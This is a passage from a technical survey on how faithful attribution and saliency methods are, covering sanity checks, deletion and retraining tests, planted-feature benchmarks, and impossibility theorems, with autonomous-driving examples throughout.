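Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute some of the failures to the images. An MNIST picture contains only one digit, so even a random network responds mainly to the digit. A good method could then produce the same map for a trained network and a random one. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem, since they tend to show one object in the centre.

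Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks with more than one candidate object. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, they combined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the object from one group. Its maps highlighted the espresso, while maps of a random network highlighted both objects.

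These results are example maps that readers have to judge by eye. That is less of a weakness than usual, because Yona and Greenfeld knew which object determined the label. Road scenes also contain many objects, so they resemble these tasks more than they resemble MNIST. But passing these checks does not show that guided backpropagation is a good method, and because the plain gradient also passed, the checks give no reason to prefer either.

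Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, criticise the randomisation test itself. One way to compare two maps is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which works patch by patch and multiplies two factors. The first compares the average scores in patches $A$ and $B$. The second is

$$\frac{c + 2\,\text{cov}(A, B)}{c + \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B)}$$

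where $c$ is a constant, var is the variance within a patch, and cov is the covariance, which measures how far the scores in the two patches rise and fall together. If the two patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second factor shrinks towards zero. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would thus pass with an almost perfect result. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why the plain gradient passes so easily.

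Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising a network from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whether or not they have been randomised. A faithful map should therefore give the lake a low score before and after randomisation, so the two maps should look partly alike. In the image network VGG-16, features such as lakes and grass did stay irrelevant after Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers.

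This second objection cannot fully explain why guided backpropagation failed the test. Adebayo and colleagues randomized layers until no trained layer was left, and guided backpropagation's maps still barely changed. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation accounts for that result better.

A different kind of test ranked the methods in a conflicting order. Binder and colleagues blurred the regions with the highest scores and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. A sanity check can show that a method is unsuitable for a task, but it cannot rank the methods that pass.

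### Deletion and insertion

Blurring the regions with the highest scores is a version of the deletion test. The usual version removes pixels in order, starting with the highest score, and records the model's output after each step. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, define the result as

$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} F_c\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

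where $x^{(k)}$ is the image without its $k$ highest-scoring pixels and $F_c$ is the output for class $c$. A faithful map should make the output drop fast and give a low result. Suppose a network's output for "pedestrian" falls to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 over three steps with one map, and to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 with another. The first map gets about 0.17 and the second gets 0.5, so the first is better. Insertion works the other way round. It begins with a blank image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high result is better.

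Both tests use the model as it is, but they handle redundant evidence badly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an OR function with two active inputs. Similarly, if a car brakes when either its camera or its radar reports an obstacle, and both report one, deleting either report alone doesn't change the decision. Whichever report is deleted first therefore looks irrelevant.

A more common worry is that images with missing pixels look unnatural. A network that was never trained on road scenes full of grey squares may give almost any output for them. The output could then drop because the deleted pixels mattered or because the squares were unfamiliar. Gevaert and colleagues limit this effect by deleting at most 15% of the pixels.

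They also compared many such tests on eight datasets. Different tests seemed to measure different properties, and results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another. More computation did not always give better results. For example, DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for deep networks, did not always beat DeepLIFT, a related method that needs less computation.

### Retraining after removal

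Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of unnatural images with a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), described in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every image.
2. Replace a share of the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Measure how far its accuracy falls. A larger fall means a better ranking.

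Because the new network is trained on images with missing pixels, such images no longer differ from its training data. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each share of missing pixels, to allow for random differences between training runs. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) recounts that several methods ranked pixels hardly better than chance.

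Other researchers have run ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, because the test takes so much computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of pixel removal with three runs each, which required training 120 networks. Grad-CAM and the paper's own method did best, while Integrated Gradients did badly despite its theoretical guarantees. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports even worse results for Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation. With these three methods, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM was again among the best.

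A deeper problem is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. In the X-ray example, a faithful map highlights the time stamp. Once the stamp is removed, a new network can learn to recognise tumours instead, and if its accuracy stays high, ROAR gives the faithful map a low score. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because, in their view, it measures which pixels carry information in the data rather than which pixels a particular model uses.

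They add that the shape of the removed region can itself reveal the answer. If a map outlines a pedestrian exactly, removing that region leaves a pedestrian-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise. A blurry map leaves a less revealing hole, which may be one reason smooth maps do well. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised its ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM's.

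In 2022, Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD, a later test that replaces missing pixels with values that look more natural than a fixed colour. This makes the images less strange, but the 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias related to blurriness in both ROAR and ROAD. Grad-CAM's maps are blurry by design, so its lead in these tests probably overstates how faithful they are.

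### Planting a feature in the data

Zhou and colleagues avoided these problems by making sure they knew which feature the network was using. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species and relabeled each photograph at random. They then altered part of every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A network whose accuracy on new images is well above 50% must be using the alteration, because nothing else predicts the label.

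They trained 100 networks of a type called ResNet-34, using five kinds of alteration: blur, brightness, hue, noise and watermarks. Seventy per cent of the networks reached more than 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all of the map's scores should fall in the region $R$ where an alteration could appear. If $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, the share that does so is

$$\text{Attr\%}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

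SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best. On average, it put 69% of its scores in regions covering 40% of the image. A map of random scores would have put about 40% there. The plain gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse, as did SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. No method came consistently close to 100%.

The methods were often better at showing that a network relied on a watermark when the watermark was present than when it was absent. A network can give the negative label because an image has no watermark, which leaves the map nothing to highlight. A car likewise relies on an absence when it keeps driving because it detects no pedestrian. SHAP was also better at identifying more visible watermarks, although people most need help with features they would otherwise overlook.

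In this experiment, a network can only become more accurate by relying more on the planted feature, so the share of scores in the right region should also rise during training. The rise was clear for SHAP on watermarks, but slight or erratic for the other combinations of method and alteration.

Zhou and colleagues tested built-in explanations in a similar way. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with attention learned this rule and reached over 97% accuracy. Only 8.6% of its attention fell on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the text, so an engineer reading the attention weights would have had almost no hint that the network relied on the articles.

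Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone, did much better, in most cases selecting the right words almost perfectly. But when Zhou and colleagues added articles that did not predict the label, the models sometimes selected those and missed articles that did. The explanation is tied to the decision because the classifier receives only the selected words, but it can still mislead a reader about which words mattered.

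### Building the network by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *AttributionLab* that a trained network may use only part of a planted feature. One of their networks reached 100% training accuracy using objects near the edge of the image, although they had designed the objects in the centre to matter as well. This is a good objection to any test that requires a map to cover the whole feature. It does little to explain why 31% of SHAP's scores fell outside the region in the bird experiment, because there was almost nothing outside it for an accurate network to use.

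Zhang and colleagues avoided training altogether and set the weights of a network themselves. Their network finds the most common colour among patches on a plain background. They combined ReLU units into a function $I_N(x)$ that equals 1 if $x$ is the number $N$ and 0 if it is any other whole number. To check whether a pixel with values $(r, g, b)$ has the target colour $(R, G, B)$, the network computes

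$$C(r, g, b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

The result is $3 - 2 = 1$ if all three values match and 0 if only two match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. Every pixel in the coloured patches therefore affects the output, so Zhang and colleagues know exactly what a correct map looks like.

Each map received a mark from 0 to 1 that combined the share of its score falling on the correct pixels with the share of those pixels it covered. The pass mark was 0.5.

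| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | When the sign of the scores does not matter | When it has to separate evidence for the output from evidence against it |
| LIME | When a good program divides the image into regions | When a worse program divides it |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | When the baseline is the true background colour | When the baseline is black |
| Grad-CAM | For evidence in favour of the output, with allowance for blur | Not designed to show evidence against it |

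The result for Integrated Gradients is worrying because the baseline was only slightly wrong. It was black, and the true background was nearly black, with a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. For a real road scene, nobody can look up the right baseline to check for such an error.

Zhang and colleagues then used their network to check the deletion and insertion tests, along with a third test, sensitivity-n, which deletes random groups of pixels and checks whether the output changes in line with their total score. They added parts to the network that send random signals whenever a pixel has an unexpected colour, to imitate what may happen when a trained network gets a strange image. They ranked the attribution methods with each test and compared each ranking with the true one. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

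| Test | Correlation with the true ranking, with random signals | Correlation without them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With the random signals switched on, the insertion test gave no information about which method was best. Real networks may react less erratically to strange images than this one does. But even without the signals, insertion and deletion agreed only moderately with the truth, so a small lead on either test is weak evidence that a method is better.

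### Breast scans

Many newer image models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. Blocking all attention to a patch deletes it more cleanly than painting over it, because the rest of the network then receives no information from it.

Poolpol and colleagues compared this with painting over patches, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tested seven methods on 116 scans. Several were made for transformers, such as Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights and gradients across layers. The table gives deletion results for four methods and for a random ranking, and lower scores are better.

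| Ranking | Black patches | White patches | Scan's darkest value | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method was much better than a random ranking, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention blocked, all four methods easily beat the random ranking. The "black" value lies far outside the normal range of the scans, so a black patch probably disturbs the model wherever it is. An engineer who had tried only black patches might have rejected informative maps.

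Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed, but their figures suggest a weaker effect for the top two methods. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout led in every column, and the small differences between them are well within the margin of error. The removal method mostly changed the size of their lead over the other methods.

Another design choice, whether the map is specific to one class, mattered more. Grad-CAM explains one class, such as "malignant", whereas raw attention weights are the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, using the size of the gradients but not their sign, its deletion result worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's raw attention. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage thus seems to come from explaining a specific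 class. The result also means that its maps for different classes differed in a useful way, unlike the husky and flute maps Rudin described.

The model was right only 57% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues correctly point out that a map can be faithful to a poor model, but they do not know whether the same methods would perform best on a more accurate model.

### Causal tests inside a language model

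Attribution methods can also score features inside a model. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once.

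Their test had three steps.

1. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the features whether a film review was positive.
2. They used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction.
3. They increased each of 116 features in turn inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

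If the scores are faithful to GPT-2, features with large scores should have large effects. The correlation between scores and effects was positive but weak. It was 0.256 with a linear probe, for which all three methods give identical scores. With a more flexible probe, it was 0.279 for SHAP and 0.278 for Integrated Gradients. A correlation of 0.28 means the scores account for about 8% of the variation in the ranking of the effects. No attribution method had a statistically reliable correlation for direction, meaning whether a feature pushes towards "wonderful" or "awful".

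The methods agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than they agreed with the measured effects. In this experiment, engineers would have been wrong to take agreement between several maps as a sign that all of them were right, as they sometimes do.

The methods explained the probe, but Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects in GPT-2, so the weak correlations do not show that the methods explained the probe wrongly. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this set-up on purpose because researchers want explanations of the language model, not the probe. SHAP's calculation is exact for the linear probe, so none of the error can come from approximating Shapley values. More likely, the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently. An engineer who explains a simplified copy of a driving policy and then applies the explanation to the original would face the same problem.

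They also tested pairs of sentences in which they knew the cause of the change, because they had either added a clause that expressed a feeling or removed the one word that did so. They measured how well SHAP identified the changed features with AUROC, here the chance that a changed feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing. SHAP reached 0.792 for added clauses but only 0.520 for removed words, even though removing the word moved GPT-2's preference in the expected direction in 77% of cases. As with the missing watermarks, the methods were worse at identifying features that were absent.

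Xie and Al-Moubayed tested one small model, one layer and one task, so the weak link they found between scores and effects might be stronger or weaker elsewhere. Their results were also unstable when they used random samples of 20 features instead of all 116.

### Models that combine images and text

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that receive an image and a question and write out their reasoning before they answer. Attribution methods made for text tend to rank words above parts of the image. When one model correctly counted two dogs, neither of two existing methods placed an image patch among its ten highest scores, many of which went to option letters and punctuation.

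Yuan and colleagues also found that visual evidence can be lost before it reaches the answer. In one example, a police officer's cap affected the answer through words in the model's reasoning, such as "wearing" and "badge". A method that counted only direct effects ranked the cap 164th out of 176 image patches. Following the strongest indirect path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to second.

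Their method, VTRACE, first estimates how much each word or patch contributes directly to each later one, and stores these values in a matrix $W$. Multiplying $W$ by itself gives the contributions that pass through one intermediate word, multiplying again gives those that pass through two, and so on. With $\gamma$ as a weight for longer paths and $T$ as the length of the sequence, the total is

$$R = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T-1} \gamma^\tau W^\tau = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

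The right-hand side, where $I$ is the identity matrix, gives the exact sum without listing the paths. Finally, VTRACE hides the whole image, the whole text and then both. It uses the resulting change in the response's likelihood to put image and text scores on the same scale.

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual questions, mainly using the model Qwen3-VL-8B. When they ranked words and image patches together, VTRACE improved the average insertion result by 7.1% and the deletion result by 18.0%. Part of this lead may come from VTRACE's final step, which adjusts the scores using almost the same measurement as the tests. But that step cannot explain the whole lead, because it cannot change the order of the patches among themselves, and VTRACE also led on one set of questions when only patches were ranked. Its insertion result there was 0.600, against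 0.563 for the next best method.

VTRACE's developers ran these tests themselves, and deletion and insertion have the weaknesses described above. VTRACE can also attribute a response only once it is complete, so in a car it could explain a decision to brake only after the model had written out its reasoning.

### Choosing a method

Grad-CAM has the best record across different image networks. It passed the sanity checks on Inception v3, did well in ROAR on CIFAR-10, passed the test on the hand-built network and shared first place on the MRI transformer. It is also one of the fastest methods, so engineers need not give up faithfulness for speed. But several of these tests did little to penalise coarse maps. ROAR seems to favour blur, Zhang and colleagues allowed for it, and Poolpol and colleagues scored whole patches. None of the tests shows that Grad-CAM could pick out a distant pedestrian.

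SHAP did best on the planted features in ResNet-34, but it is slow unless someone trains a network such as FastSHAP to estimate its values. Integrated Gradients can be accurate when its baseline is right, but users can seldom check whether it is. Guided backpropagation did well in a test by Binder and colleagues that blurred parts of the image, but badly in ROAR, so how one rates it depends on which test one trusts.

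Because the results vary so much between networks, a method's success on one network is weak evidence that it will work on another. Zhou and colleagues recommend training a version of the model that has to use a known feature, then checking whether the chosen method highlights it. For a driving network, an engineer could add to the camera images a small mark that predicts when the car should brake. If the method fails to highlight the mark, the engineer should not trust it to find an unknown fault on the road.

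## Mathematical limits on what a map can tell

Some maps failed these tests because of a poor approximation or a badly chosen baseline. But even with exact scores, a reader may not be able to work out what the system would do if something in the scene changed, which is usually the question in driving.

### Same probabilities, different gradients

Many classifiers, and many policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, work in two steps. The network first computes a raw score $f_i(x)$, called a logit, for each class or action $i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

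$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Attribution methods often explain a logit instead of a probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show why this is risky. Other researchers had already found that a small change to an image can alter its map while the prediction stays the same. Srinivas and Fleuret left the image alone and changed the network, by adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit:

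$$\frac{e^{f_i(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = p_i(x)$$

The factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels, so the new network gives the same probabilities as the old one for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any smooth function, the new gradient can be any vector at a given input.

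Suppose a car chooses between braking and carrying on. Let $x_1$ be how clearly a pedestrian shows in the image and $x_2$ the brightness of the sky, and let both equal 1. The logit for braking is $2x_1$ and the logit for carrying on is 0.

| | Original network | $10x_2$ added to both logits | $2x_1$ subtracted from both logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for braking and carrying on | 2 and 0 | 12 and 10 | 0 and −2 |
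| Probability of braking | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the braking logit (pedestrian, sky) | (2, 0) | (2, 10) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient of the braking probability | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) |

The three networks behave identically in every scene. Yet a gradient map of the braking logit would mostly highlight the sky for the second network and would be blank for the third. Integrated Gradients has the same problem. With a baseline of 0, it would give the sky a score of 10 in the second network.

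The last row is the same for all three networks because the gradient of a probability is

$$\nabla p_i = p_i \Big(\nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j\Big)$$

Because the probabilities sum to 1, adding $g$ adds $\nabla g$ to both terms in the brackets, and the two additions cancel. Adding $g$ also leaves the blur maps described earlier unchanged, because they compare action probabilities.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a real image network, VGG19, altered in a way that left its probabilities unchanged. Heat maps based on the altered network's logits tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the class, while maps based on probabilities stayed the same. That alteration was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could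 also produce networks with the same outputs and very different logit gradients. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not prevent this.

In practice, logit gradients often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a logit also reflects what images of its class typically look like. Gradient maps improved when they trained networks to strengthen this link between the logit and the typical image, and got worse when they weakened it. If they are right, a map for "pedestrian" may partly show what pedestrians look like rather than what made the network choose "pedestrian" over "plastic bag".

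By other measures, switching to probabilities helps only some methods. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods related to Grad-CAM did better when explaining probabilities, but methods related to Integrated Gradients did better with logits. For a choice between two actions, an engineer could instead explain the difference between their logits. This difference is directly relevant to the choice, and any function added to both logits cancels out.

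### The impossibility theorems

A more general limit concerns methods that have two apparently desirable properties. One is completeness, described earlier, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in the journal PNAS in 2024, extend to random baselines:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $X$ is the baseline, which can be a single input, as in Integrated Gradients, or a random draw from the training data, as in SHAP. The other property, linearity, means that whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

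Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether such scores can show how the output would change if one feature moved a little, for example whether it would rise or fall. Take two models with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of $x = 2$. The output of each model follows straight lines between these points:

| | $x = 0$ | $x = 1.5$ | $x = 2$ | $x = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
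| Model B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(2) - f(0)$, which is 1 for both models, even though increasing $x$ slightly from 2 raises A's output and lowers B's. Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. If A kept its values from 1.5 to 2.5 but had an output of 4 at $x = 0$, its score would change to −3.

Now suppose that a reader who sees a score of 1 answers "falling" with probability $q$. The reader is right about B with probability $q$ and about A with probability $1 - q$, and these always add up to 1. Let Sens be the reader's lowest chance of being right over all models in which the output falls, and Spec the lowest chance over all models in which it rises. Then

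$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1$$

A reader who tosses a coin and ignores the map gets exactly 1, so the map guarantees nothing better than guessing.

With more features, the same argument works for models that depend on only one of them, because linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case. The argument requires a baseline that can fall outside the small range of changes being considered, and a class of models flexible enough to bend between that range and the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues show that ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough. They also prove the result for any two patterns of local behaviour, not just rising and falling.

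So a positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's measure of survival.

### How often the scores mislead

The theorem is about the worst case, and the scores may be much more reliable for a trained driving network than for the worst network in its class. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider a family of very simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that at $x = 1$ the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

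For example, let $n = 2$ and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The score is $0.36a - 1$, and the model's slope is $2a - 1$. When $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens in about 31% of draws, the output is rising but the score is negative.

The proof seems to hold only if the baseline averages about zero, although the paper does not list this condition. A fixed baseline of 0.9 meets the listed conditions but gives the wrong sign in only about 1% of draws. A baseline close to the input makes the score behave more like a gradient.

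Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted whether the output would rise or fall, or whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

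The image results are weaker evidence against heat maps than they may seem, because each test changed a single pixel, while passengers and monitors need information about whole objects. Zhou and colleagues found that SHAP carried some information about whole watermarks, which is compatible with the single-pixel results. SHAP works by removing features, so it is better suited to showing the effect of removing a feature than of adjusting it slightly.

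### What the theorems leave open

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough change, the gradient can always distinguish a feature that matters from one that does not. The guarantee does not extend to larger changes, such as removing a pedestrian. Grad-CAM is not complete either, so the theorem does not cover it, but that does not give it a guarantee of its own.

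An engineer can also skip the map and query the model directly. Suppose the output either stays at zero or departs from it by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere as a feature moves over a distance $\delta$. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit, any such bump must be at least $2\varepsilon/L$ wide. A random query then hits it with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and $n$ queries find it with probability

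$$\text{Sens} = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries have a 92% chance of at least one success. There are no false alarms, because a model that ignores the feature never changes its output. But if ten features can change together, the chance per query falls to roughly $0.4^{10}$, or one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of success would then take about 20,000 queries. Run one after another at 2 milliseconds each, these would take 40 seconds.

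Answering a narrower question, such as whether a car would still brake if one object were erased from the image, takes much less computation. A program can erase the object and run the policy again. This takes one forward pass, which is less than most maps need, but the edited image may be unlike the images the network was trained on.

Simpler models are another way out. In a linear model, the gradient gives the exact effect of any change. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how simple a model has to be. They start with the set of functions that an engineer thinks the model might be. The prediction rules out some of these, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set than the prediction alone:

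$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

The Rademacher complexity $R_n$ measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels on $n$ inputs. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth.

A function's slope at one point can be almost useless for predicting its output elsewhere. For example, the output of $f(x) = x + 0.001 \sin(5000x)$ is always within 0.001 of $x$, but its slope swings between −4 and 6. Gradients become informative if they are bounded and cannot change too fast. If the slope is 3 and changes by at most 2 per unit of input, moving the input by 0.1 must change the output by between 0.29 and 0.31. Günther and colleagues show that a developer can also make a gradient informative by certifying that it is stable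 throughout a region around the input.

Their theorems cover only tabular data, and an explanation can count as informative while ruling out too little to be useful. A driving network would also require proof of the limit on how fast its gradient changes. Xing and colleagues provided no such proof for the policy they retrained.

Correlated inputs make it hard to score features individually, even in simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features instead can solve the problem. Correlation also lets equally accurate networks rely on different inputs. If a camera and a radar both measure the distance to the car ahead, one network may rely on the camera and another on the radar, so a faithful ranking of the inputs has to differ between the two networks. *The Attribution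 Impossibility* (2026) bases a general proof on this kind of conflict. An operator who had learned to read one network's maps might therefore have to relearn how to read them after a software update, even if the car drove just as well.

### Why methods disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all do the same kind of thing. Each fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, to the network's behaviour around the input:

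$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input $x$, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $g$ and $f$ after that change. The methods differ in their choice of $\xi$ and $\ell$. The gradient uses extremely small changes, SmoothGrad adds random noise, Integrated Gradients scales the input down towards the baseline, and SHAP, LIME and occlusion switch features off.

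The earlier example, $\min(1, x)$ at $x = 2$, shows how this leads to disagreement. The table uses each method's average slope to predict what happens when $x$ falls.

| | Average slope | Change if $x$ falls to 1.5 | Change if $x$ falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change | | 0 | −1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, with noise of standard deviation 1 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |

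The gradient accurately describes the effect of the small change, while Integrated Gradients does so for the large one. Han and colleagues prove that this limitation is unavoidable when the network is more complex than the simple model used to explain it, because an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must then fit badly in another.

The same pattern appeared in a network that predicts life expectancy from data about countries, where the best method depended largely on the choice of test. Each test altered the features that a method had ranked lowest, which should have had little effect. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and occlusion did best when those features were set to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added.

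For continuous inputs such as pixel values, Han and colleagues recommend methods like the gradient and SmoothGrad, because these recover the weights of a linear model exactly. This advice is sensible for questions about small changes, such as whether sensor noise could alter a decision. It is less useful for asking whether a car would still brake if the pedestrian were removed, even though pixels are continuous. Someone who can use only one map at run time should decide which kind of change matters before choosing a method. Averaging several maps does not remove the need to choose, because the average mixes answers to different questions.

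The same method can also give different answers with different settings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* organises methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs to sample, and which quantity to pass back through the network. Its main example is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 when there is a pedestrian and $x_2$ is 1 when the pedestrian is in the car's path. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, an empty road, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of ½. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, a pedestrian on the pavement, it gives the pedestrian's position a score of 1 and the pedestrian's presence a score of 0. Both maps are correct, each relative to its own baseline.

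The survey concludes that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. It proposes a checklist for reporting the choices, which would prevent some confusion, but the impossibility theorems would still apply. Models A and B have the same score with the same method, baseline and path, so a complete checklist would be identical for both. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both requirements in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, but satisfying them does not answer the reader's question. The survey wrongly describes this result as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

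### Faithfulness as predicting interventions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness in a way that makes the question explicit. They judge an attribution against a stated set of interventions, and it must meet two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance $\xi$, so that $|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$, where $\Delta \ell$ is the actual change in the output's logit and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the predicted one.
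- **Validity:** the model's training covered the kind of input that the intervention creates.

Setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 1 in both Model A and Model B, as the score of 1 predicts, so the score is faithful for that intervention if training included inputs of 0. Raising $x$ to 2.2 raises the output by 0.2 in A and lowers it by 0.2 in B, so any prediction based on the score is off by at least 0.2 for at least one model. The theorem still holds under this definition, but developers must state what their maps can be used to predict.

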